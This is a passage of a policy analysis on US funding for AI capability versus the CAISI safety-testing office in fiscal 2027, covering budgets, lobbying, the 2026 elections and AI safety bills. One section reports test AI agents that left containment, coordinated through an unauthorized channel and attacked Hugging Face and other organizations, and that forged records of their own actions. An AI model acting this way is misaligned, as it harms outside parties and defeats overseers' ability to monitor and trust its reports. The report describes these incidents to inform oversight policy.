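The sums spent on lobbying are also small compared with the benefits at stake. The tax credit on a single $10 billion chip factory is now worth $3.5 billion, about 27 times what lobbyists received for all AI-related work in 2025. If lobbying reliably secured such benefits, companies should be spending far more on it. They may spend so little because extra lobbying has little effect, or because legislators have other reasons to give them what they want.

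The industry's total spending also hides its disagreements. Public First's $63 million is strong evidence against the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Even Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

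Money goes further in blocking a bill than in passing one. As NDTV Profit points out, a new law has to get through both chambers and avoid a veto, so an opponent needs to stop it only once. This helps companies that want to prevent regulation more than those that want a new subsidy, and it puts supporters of a larger CAISI budget at a disadvantage even when nobody is lobbying against them.

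## 2026: the contest over the 2027 budget

Funding for AI capability, as well as safety, was hard to get through Congress in 2026. By November 30, Congress had approved neither the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure nor the $28 million requested for CAISI, though the two requests faced different obstacles.

### What the $46 billion would buy

The largest part appears to be the $29.5 billion that the Defense Department requested for its "AI Arsenal initiative". *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes a plan for highly secure data centers, AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (the chips that do most AI computing). The plan also includes a fund for energy systems, manufacturing, communications networks and logistics, so some of the money may pay for things other than computers.

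The $46 billion made up 13 percent of the $350 billion reconciliation package. The package also included $113.1 billion to expand the defense industry, $53.6 billion for drones and $17.1 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, according to MeriTalk.

The department argued that reconciliation gave it the flexibility to make large, one-time investments. A data center is only partly a one-time investment, because its chips and servers wear out or become outdated. If half of the $29.5 billion bought equipment that lasts five years, replacing it would cost about $3 billion a year, more than 100 times the request for CAISI.

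Officials defended the 2027 defense budget on grounds of security and jobs. At the Pentagon's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, listed AI and data infrastructure among the president's priorities, along with Golden Dome and drones. He warned that adversaries were advancing "across every warfighting domain" and said the budget could generate over 800,000 jobs. That estimate covers the whole $1.5 trillion budget, including ships, munitions and housing. The budget would grow by 42 percent, or about $444 billion. If all the jobs came from that increase, each would cost about $555,000.

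### Why Republican appropriators resisted

The House Appropriations Committee objected to using reconciliation, arguing that the military's recurring purchases belong in the annual bills because reconciliation has its own timetable and involves other committees. Appropriators also had an institutional reason to object, since they lose control of any money that moves to reconciliation. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that by July, top Republican appropriators had "poured cold water" on another reconciliation bill.

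The Senate Appropriations Committee then moved nearly $69 billion of the requested $350 billion in reconciliation money into its regular defense bill. About four-fifths of the package still had no other source of money. MeriTalk names Golden Dome, autonomous systems and munitions among the programs the committee chose to fund this way. Its partial list does not include AI infrastructure.

The committee gave Golden Dome $9.4 billion, about 54 percent of the total request. It provided $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, less than 12 percent of the $53.6 billion the administration wanted for drones. If the committee had funded the same share of the request for AI infrastructure, it would have provided about $5.3 billion, still 190 times the request for CAISI.

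This episode complicates the explanations based on concentrated benefits and security. The AI infrastructure request had wealthy suppliers, a foreign rival, a countable product and the president's support, but it had still received no money two months into the fiscal year. Appropriators moved faster on weapons that already had production lines and accounts. The simplest explanation is the war with Iran, which began on February 28 and used up munitions that the military had to replace. The weapons also have many more suppliers. The F-35 fighter program alone has over 2,100, Hurst said, whereas a few companies make most advanced AI chips.

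### AI programs without an account of their own

The war also cut into money for AI software. Lackey explains that military commands mostly pay for this software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also cover training, flight hours and repairs. The department told Congress in May that operations in Iran had cost $29 billion, and the Navy was already canceling exercises.

In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, of which $67.1 billion was for defense. The request had no dedicated line for the AI software that the president had ordered agencies to adopt that month. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military, so he has a financial interest in a separate line. His description still shows that AI capability can lose out on funding when it has to share an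 account with fuel and training, much as CAISI shares a bill with the FBI and the weather service.

### Less money for science

The administration proposed cutting general research in the same budget. It requested nearly 55 percent less for the NSF, according to *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, which represents social science associations. It also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by at least $5 billion, to $41 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

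The administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by $993 million, which it said would reduce "wasteful spending" (GovExec, 2026). Two-thirds of that cut would come from ending the $663 million in local projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would still fall by about $330 million, or 28 percent.

CAISI was an exception. The request would raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million, by NIST's figures. IFP puts the request at $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. Either way, the administration wanted to more than double the testing office's budget while cutting that of the laboratory that houses it by more than half. This suggests that the administration did not regard AI testing as just another civilian science program.

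Appropriators in both chambers rejected much of the cut to the NSF:

| | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | House committee bill | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF** | $8.75 billion | About $3.9 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| **NIST** | $1.85 billion, or $1.18 billion without local projects | About $0.85 billion | About $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |

The House figure for NIST comes from Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026), and the Senate figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

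The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill's treatment of NIST supports the jobs explanation. The committee cut NIST's laboratory programs by $119 million, or 14 percent, to $725 million, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. But it kept all $175 million for a program the administration had wanted to end, which helps small manufacturers create and preserve jobs. That is more than 17 times what CAISI receives.

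The cut also makes CAISI's increase harder to grant. If the House committee gave CAISI the $28 million within the smaller laboratory budget, NIST's other laboratory programs would lose $136 million instead of $119 million. The administration's request therefore makes CAISI compete for money with scientists at NIST, its parent agency.

### Where CAISI's sum would appear

As in 2026, any funding figure for CAISI would probably appear in the documents accompanying the bills. The Senate committee's summary mentions AI as a field of research at NIST and the NSF but gives no figure for CAISI.

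The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. It labeled the text a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend and approve a bill. The heading still has a June date with the day left blank, which suggests that the committee had planned to act five months earlier.

Until Congress finishes the bills, CAISI operates under the stopgap that runs to December 11, which may leave it with less money than it had in 2026. That year it had a $10 million appropriation and part of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computing projects. IFP therefore puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. If CAISI used the loan on schedule and nothing has replaced it, an appropriation held at $10 million would cut its funding by about a third. Funding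 levels were still unsettled in late November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### Twenty million or a hundred million

Two House proposals in June would have authorized very different sums for CAISI, and reports about them are easy to confuse.

The figure of $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4. The draft would also override some state AI laws and require developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Unions and advocacy groups attacked the limits on state laws. The draft lost most Democratic support and nearly all chance of passing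 in this Congress because of the same objection, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is a narrower bill that takes up the draft's CAISI provisions. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, compared with $300 million over three years in the draft. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25.

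Members of both parties on the committee thought $20 million was too little. Chairman Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said he supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment, FedScoop reported. Obernolte withdrew it, along with another that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

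Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, attributes the low figure instead to a House rule. The rule reportedly keeps new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI, and stopped larger amendments before members formally introduced them. Obernolte evidently presented his amendment, since Roll Call quotes him discussing it at the meeting, but the ceiling could explain why he didn't ask for a vote. If Transformer is right, the $20 million reflects a procedural limit and is weak evidence of how much the committee thought CAISI needed.

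The bill might even hold CAISI's budget down, because it would authorize $8 million less per year than the administration requested for 2027. CAISI has no authorized level now, so appropriators can choose any figure. If the bill became law, opponents of a $28 million appropriation could object that it exceeded what Congress had just authorized. But a permanent legal basis would make the office harder to abolish, and its supporters may reasonably value that more than the $8 million.

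Michael Kratsios added his support at the July hearing, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In reply to Obernolte, he called for an organization that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of government work between private-sector jobs, and said that this "does require resources". The president's science adviser, the bill's sponsor and the leaders of both parties on the science committee all supported a larger budget, but none of them takes part in the negotiations among appropriators that set the annual sum.

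### Two directors in four months

CAISI's leadership kept changing while Congress debated the center's budget. In April, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. It acted after realizing he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

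CAISI also lost much of its public role. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that in June the administration ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about reports of that order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

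The halt may have had exceptions. CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. CAISI may have published it in the few days before the reported order, or the order may not have covered assessments of Chinese models.

By mid-October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties still include voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They also include assessing foreign competitors and ensuring American "dominance" in international standards.

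The administration also planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear political pressure on the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

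These events weaken CAISI's case for a larger budget. Its public reports were the closest thing it had to output that could be counted. Without them, a legislator who wants to defend the $28 million has little to show colleagues and no new evidence to persuade those who doubt that testing works. With no permanent director, CAISI also lacks someone whose main job is to argue for it.

### The accounts at the end of November

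The table shows the position for fiscal 2027 on November 30, 2026.

| | Requested | Authorized | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI infrastructure** | $46 billion | Reconciliation would need no separate authorization | Nothing |
| **CAISI** | $28 million | Nothing; H.R. 9363 would permit $20 million a year | About $10 million a year under the stopgap, until December 11 |

CAISI had done better than AI infrastructure in this narrow sense, because it had money to operate. But the comparison covers only one large request and one small office, and governments and companies were already building data centers with other money.

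### How the ratio depends on what counts

The ratio of capability to safety spending varies enormously depending on how the two are defined, partly because military safety research is hard to count. In June a presidential memorandum made "assurance" one of four goals for AI in national security, Lackey notes. Assurance means establishing that a system will behave as intended, and much of that work would count as safety spending. The House intelligence committee also approved a bill that would expand the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, which gives no sum. The same bill would significantly increase funding for intelligence agencies to use advanced AI models.

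To include this work, the middle row below adds an assumed $200 million a year in military spending on AI assurance, or 0.1% of the $203 billion for research, development and testing in the Senate's defense bill. The row also includes, as safety spending, all $173 million that NIST requested for measurement and standards in emerging technologies, although some of that is for work unrelated to AI safety.

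| Definition | Capability | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow, requested for 2027** | AI infrastructure: $46 billion | CAISI: $28 million | 1,640 to 1 |
| **Generous to safety, requested for 2027** | AI infrastructure: $46 billion | NIST's emerging technology work and assumed military assurance: $373 million | 123 to 1 |
| **Selected civilian programs, enacted for 2026** | Research computing: $30 million | All of NIST's AI research: $55 million | 0.5 to 1 |

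The first ratio is about 3,000 times the last. Under the last definition, safety receives more money than capability, but only because that definition excludes the military, the chip subsidies and nearly all other AI research. Adding the tax credit for a single $10 billion chip factory raises the last ratio from 0.5 to 64.

The assumed $200 million could easily be too low. But military assurance spending would have to reach about $4.4 billion, more than 2 percent of the research money in the Senate's defense bill, to bring the middle ratio down to 10 to 1. A large gap is therefore likely under any definition that includes the main capability programs, although nobody can reliably estimate its size.

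### How much of the gap is the price of hardware

Testing would cost far less than data centers even if Congress funded all the testing CAISI's supporters want. IFP estimated that CAISI could run basic tests for the most serious dangers and set some basic standards for $26 million a year. With the full $84 million, it could also test new models regularly and thoroughly and work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI.

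If Congress provided the full $84 million, the AI infrastructure request would still be nearly 550 times as large. IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match the United Kingdom's spending on its institute as a share of the government budget, which would make the ratio 54 to 1. Most of the 1,640 to 1 ratio therefore reflects the price of hardware, and even a legislator who valued safety highly might approve a budget with a ratio in the hundreds.

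The $18 million gap between CAISI's appropriation and the administration's request is about 0.02 percent of the $81.1 billion in the Senate committee's bill, so cost does little to explain the gap.

### How many people CAISI could hire

Safety research may also get little money because there are few people to hire. IFP's $84 million estimate provides a way to test this explanation, since most of the money would pay for staff.

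IFP assumed that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It then added 10 percent for overhead, and on top of that total another 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. The budget for N people is therefore

N × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

or about $454,000 per person. This gives the number of people that each budget would support:

| Yearly budget | People |
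|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation for 2026) | 22 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 |
| $28 million (request for 2027) | 62 |
| $84 million (IFP's full plan) | 185 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's amendment) | 220 |

Growing from 33 people to 185 in one year would be very hard for CAISI. It would take three years if its staff doubled every year, and five at 50 percent annual growth. A sudden increase to $84 million could therefore leave money unspent or lead CAISI to hire people it shouldn't. But one doubling would take it to 66 people, slightly more than the $28 million would support. The shortage of people is a reason to increase the budget in steps, but a weak reason for three years at $10 million.

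Appropriators can also give an office more than one year to spend its money. The Senate draft does this for the International Trade Administration, which may keep $102 million of its $590 million until September 2028. With the same arrangement, CAISI could hire carefully without losing unspent money at the end of the year.

The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, which suggests that a government can recruit on a larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited the institute with finding several weaknesses in recent models and credited CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that the companies did not list. The American government may find recruiting harder because most leading AI companies are in the United States and can hire the same people.

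### What money can do about the pay gap

The pay gap that Kratsios described is partly due to a legal limit on federal salaries. IFP based its figure on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Senior researchers and team leaders would need higher salaries, which IFP notes NIST can pay under special hiring rules. Obernolte's second amendment would have removed a limit on hiring such experts. A Senate bill to establish CAISI in law would also expand the government's power to hire AI specialists, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

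If 30 senior people each needed another $300,000 a year, the raises would cost $9 million, which is nearly all of CAISI's appropriation but only about a tenth of the $84 million. With such a small budget, CAISI can't offer competitive salaries without giving up most of its staff. Even generous special pay might not match what AI companies offer, so CAISI would still depend on people who want to work in government for a few years.

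Congress could fund some of the work without federal hiring. Researchers still don't know how to test reliably for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let someone control a model, or for resistance to deliberate attacks. IFP expects far more people could usefully work on these problems, many of them outside the government. Grants to universities and contracts with testing organizations could fund these researchers, whose pay would not be limited by federal salary scales. A proposed NIST foundation could also use private donations for fellowships, but donations can't replace CAISI's core budget.

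These estimates should be treated with some caution. IFP signed the April letter asking for more money, and it consulted people at AI testing organizations, some of which might receive contracts. It also assumed that CAISI would have stable leadership and that other agencies would use its results, neither of which was true in late 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks the power as well as the resources to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. Another $18 million might achieve little if the departure of two directors within months deters good researchers, or if CAISI can't publish what they find.

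CAISI might also get money from NIST's existing research funds. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 percent of a roughly $1.1 billion research account, or some $770 million. Moving $18 million to CAISI would take just over 2 percent of that. But besides capping CAISI's share, the 2026 agreement restricted how agencies could move funds between programs, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* describes, so NIST would probably have needed the appropriators' consent for a large transfer. The administration could have asked for that consent during 2026, without waiting for Congress to pass the 2027 budget.

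## Autumn 2026: an organized public, and what it asks for

While Congress left both 2027 requests unfunded, AI became an election issue. By the end of November, people worried about AI had the support of a House caucus and dozens of advocacy groups, and many bills addressed their concerns. This support tests the claim that AI safety has no constituency. But few of these people were asking for research money, which raises the question of what they wanted.

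### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from a review by the research organizations Redwood Research and METR, as reported in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

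No human had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI did not notice for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The reviewers also found that agents had forged records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, though the reviewers described the forgery as small-scale. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also left test environments and hacked other organizations.

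### When a visible failure changes an agenda

Political scientists call a sudden failure of this kind a focusing event. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that Congress is most likely to act when three things coincide: a problem that people recognize, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and a favorable political situation, such as a new majority. A disaster can draw attention to the problem, but Kingdon found that it seldom makes an issue prominent by itself. It usually has to confirm an existing worry or be followed by similar events. The opportunity for action also passes quickly.

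Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. An event's effect depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had organized to press for earthquake research and prevention, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed hurricane relief.

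The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows that one event can produce both rules and research. Congress had argued about oil spill law for more than a decade before the tanker ran aground off Alaska. In 1990, it passed a law that made polluters liable for more of the damage, required safer tankers and set up a federal research program.

The July attack fits most of Birkland's definition, but it harmed only one company and left no damage that voters could see. It did confirm an existing worry. The Associated Press's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House meeting that April at which Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". At the same meeting, Missouri Republican Eric Burlison asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms.

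A proposal was ready too, since the House science committee had approved its CAISI bill in June, but the political situation was unfavorable. In September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, called the incidents "warning shots" and asked House leaders to bring AI bills to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The House then left a day early for a recess that lasted through the elections.

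The attack therefore changed what legislators discussed more than what they funded, since the September stopgap made no reported exception for AI testing.

### What voters said in November

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor, which together make up the widely quoted 56 percent.

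Accounts differ on which issue those voters were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* says it was data centers, while *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says it was "AI and data centers". Under the second wording, someone angry about a local construction site and someone afraid of human extinction would give the same answer.

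Voters in the exit poll could also call several issues major factors at once. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3 percent chose AI data centers when NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country. The two results are compatible if many voters cared about data centers but cared more about prices. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans in the exit poll called the issue crucial or major.

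Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for a public vote before construction. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* lists one defeat for the restrictions, in Harwood, North Dakota, while Reason counts two. Crowell & Moring counted more than 40 that passed, and trackers differ on which measures to include.

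Opponents in these places had gotten a measure onto the ballot, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere. But 76 percent of voters in the exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

This changes the politics of credit claiming. In Ohio, Republican senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown after a campaign that prominently featured his votes for data center tax breaks. The president of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, said those votes hurt him. Arnold thought voters could trace visible contributions of this kind to a legislator. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", turned against data centers before the election but still lost.

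It is hard to say how many votes the issue moved. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, which made it difficult to stand out by opposing them. Republicans were also unpopular for many other reasons.

Opponents of data centers could narrow the gap between capability and safety spending without increasing safety funding. Repealing the Texas exemption alone would end a tax break worth far more than any proposed increase in CAISI's budget.

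### Power bills or catastrophe

Surveys that ask people why they oppose data centers suggest that catastrophe is a minority concern. In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults, 65 percent of whom opposed data centers in their communities. The researchers then asked for reasons in respondents' own words, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the results:

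| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Environmental damage, including water use** | 28% |
| **Quality of life, such as noise** | 15% |
| **Distrust of AI and the AI industry** | 13% |
| **Higher utility costs** | 10% |

Local and environmental reasons add up to 53 percent, about four times the 13 percent who expressed distrust of AI. That distrust includes more than fear of catastrophe. One respondent wanted AI to be "proven safe" before companies deployed it widely, a demand that could cover anything from bad medical advice to a loss of control.

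If the 56 percent in the exit poll had the same mix of reasons, distrust of AI would have been the main reason for about 11 percent of voters, since it makes up 13 of the 66 points in the table. The true share could be higher if the exit poll question mentioned AI separately, or lower if some voters were thinking only of a local project. Eleven percent of voters could decide many close elections if they agreed on what they wanted.

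Other surveys show that the two kinds of concern overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters also opposed data centers in their communities. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the past year. Brendan Steinhauser, whose group campaigns for AI safety, thinks data centers symbolize wider fears about jobs, prices and the power of technology companies.

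The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A developer can satisfy people who object to noise or water use by building in another state, but the AI systems trained there will be no safer.

### What the organized groups want

Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to the Democratic leaders in both chambers about who should chair committees that deal with AI. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, they wanted chairs who would support binding rules, protect state AI laws and refuse money from the technology industry's super PACs, but they set no condition about research funding.

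ARI, one of the four organizations that led this effort, had also organized the April letter asking for more money for CAISI. An organization can make both requests, but the new letter had about twice as many signatories. It also came when the groups had the most influence, just after an election and before party leaders had settled the committees.

Three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites the July attack as a reason for the caucus. The caucus plans to promote AI safety bills, arrange briefings after incidents, advise congressional offices, raise public awareness and help shape federal policy, but its plans don't mention research funding.

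The caucus began with three chairs, one of them a Republican, and 26 other members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the presence of those seven as notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The members include Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, who both wanted $100 million for CAISI. A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve a bill or spend money, but supporters of a larger budget can use it to find allies.

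### The dispute over a select committee

Some Democrats want a new committee for AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed one in November, while Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but the senators in line to chair existing committees were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden wanted to "see the specifics" and Bernie Sanders did not endorse the plan, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Schumer won the leadership election on December 1 without taking a position on the proposal.

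In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming chairs then lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

Ted Cruz also opposed taking the subject away from the Commerce Committee, which he chairs until January. But he said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". He helped block the bill to establish the safety institute in 2024, so this statement may be an opening for the institute's supporters.

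A select committee could help a small safety budget by giving several senators a reason to specialize in the subject and reporters hearings to cover. But appropriators would still set CAISI's budget unless Congress gave the committee unusual powers.

### Fourteen proposals, two of them about research money

The table sorts 14 bills and planned bills on AI safety by their main instrument. Most come from Crowell & Moring's survey. The rest come from MeriTalk, the House science committee and ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, which lists bills that the ten House members asked their leaders to advance.

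| Main instrument | Proposals | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Bans and pauses** | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; Human Control Over AI Act | Developers |
| **Licensing and government testing** | American AI Security Act; SAFE AI Act | Developers and the agencies doing the tests |
| **Audits, reporting and standards** | FRONTIER Act; AI Foundation Model Transparency Act; AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act; Stop Rogue AI Act; Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act | Developers, NIST and agencies that use AI |
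| **Liability** | AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act | Developers and operators |
| **Emergency powers** | AI Kill Switch Act | Developers |
| **Research and testing money** | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363); CREATE AI Act | Taxpayers |

Some proposals combine several policy tools. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

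Only two of the 14 bills, H.R. 9363 (the CAISI bill) and the CREATE AI Act, are mainly about money for research or testing. The CREATE AI Act would establish in law the National AI Research Resource, which serves capability research as well as safety research. None of the 14 is mainly a grant program for safety research. Longer bills may contain smaller research provisions, and Congress has many other AI bills before it, so the count shows only what these sponsors emphasized.

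Neither funding bill would itself provide any money. Every bill that has not become law expires when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Why concern turns into rules

Rules cost the government little. If Congress required ten developers to pay $10 million each for yearly audits, that would fund $100 million of testing, as much as Obernolte wanted for CAISI, without taking money from other programs. The government would still need staff to enforce the requirement, but far fewer than it would need to do the audits itself.

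A rule also has an identifiable opponent, which makes it easier to campaign for. In his victory speech, Georgia senator Jon Ossoff attacked "the titans of Silicon Valley". Wilson's entrepreneurial politics depends on this kind of conflict. A bigger research budget has no such opponent, and campaigners would have to explain why NIST needs more engineers.

Legislators can also announce a rule in one sentence. The day after the election, Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari called for "a pause on advanced AI development" on the first day of the new Congress. Voters can understand that demand without knowing anything about the budget. It is a clear case of what Mayhew called position taking.

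Democrats may also prefer rules while Trump is president because they doubt that his administration would spend research money as Congress intended. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House science committee, accuses agencies of withholding money to use it for "their own pet projects". She wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about spending. But rules would also depend on the administration, which would have to enforce them.

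Congress can investigate without new money or the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' promises to investigate Nvidia's sales to China, Google's treatment of schools, and the surveillance technology that the Department of Homeland Security buys. These subjects are important, but investigating them would not produce a better way to test an AI model.

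In the next two years, a larger research budget may be easier to obtain than the rules that most campaigners want. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so Democrats could need as many as 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. Money for CAISI, however, can go into a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway, and the administration has already asked for an increase.

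Democrats also disagree among themselves about rules. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping regulation. In November, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. She may have to advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Disputes over rules can delay research money in the same bill, as happened with the Great American AI Act.

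### Are rules the better remedy?

There is a good argument for putting rules first, as campaigners do. Developers create the risk and profit from the technology, so it seems fair for them to pay for precautions. A law can require every large developer to take a precaution within months, while a research grant may produce nothing useful for years.

Some failures behind the July attack also look like ones that a rule could address without new science. A developer can watch its agents more closely, cut off their access to outside systems and report incidents promptly. The ten House members drew this conclusion in their letter, writing that Congress must make sure companies adopt "robust monitoring and independent oversight".

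The main objection is that a rule can't be enforced well without good tests. An auditor who relies on an agent's records needs a way to detect forged ones. According to IFP, nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden backdoors. If Congress required audits for them now, companies might pass because the tests were poor.

Let L be the expected loss from dangerous flaws, d the share of that loss due to flaws that tests can detect, and a the share of detected flaws that developers fix before releasing a model. The loss prevented is

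d × a × L

Suppose that with no binding rule and weak tests, d is 0.1 and a is 0.2, so testing prevents 2 percent of the loss. A strict rule that raises a to 0.9 would increase this to 9 percent. Research that raises d to 0.5 without a rule would increase it to 10 percent. Doing both would prevent 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why each measure makes the other more valuable.

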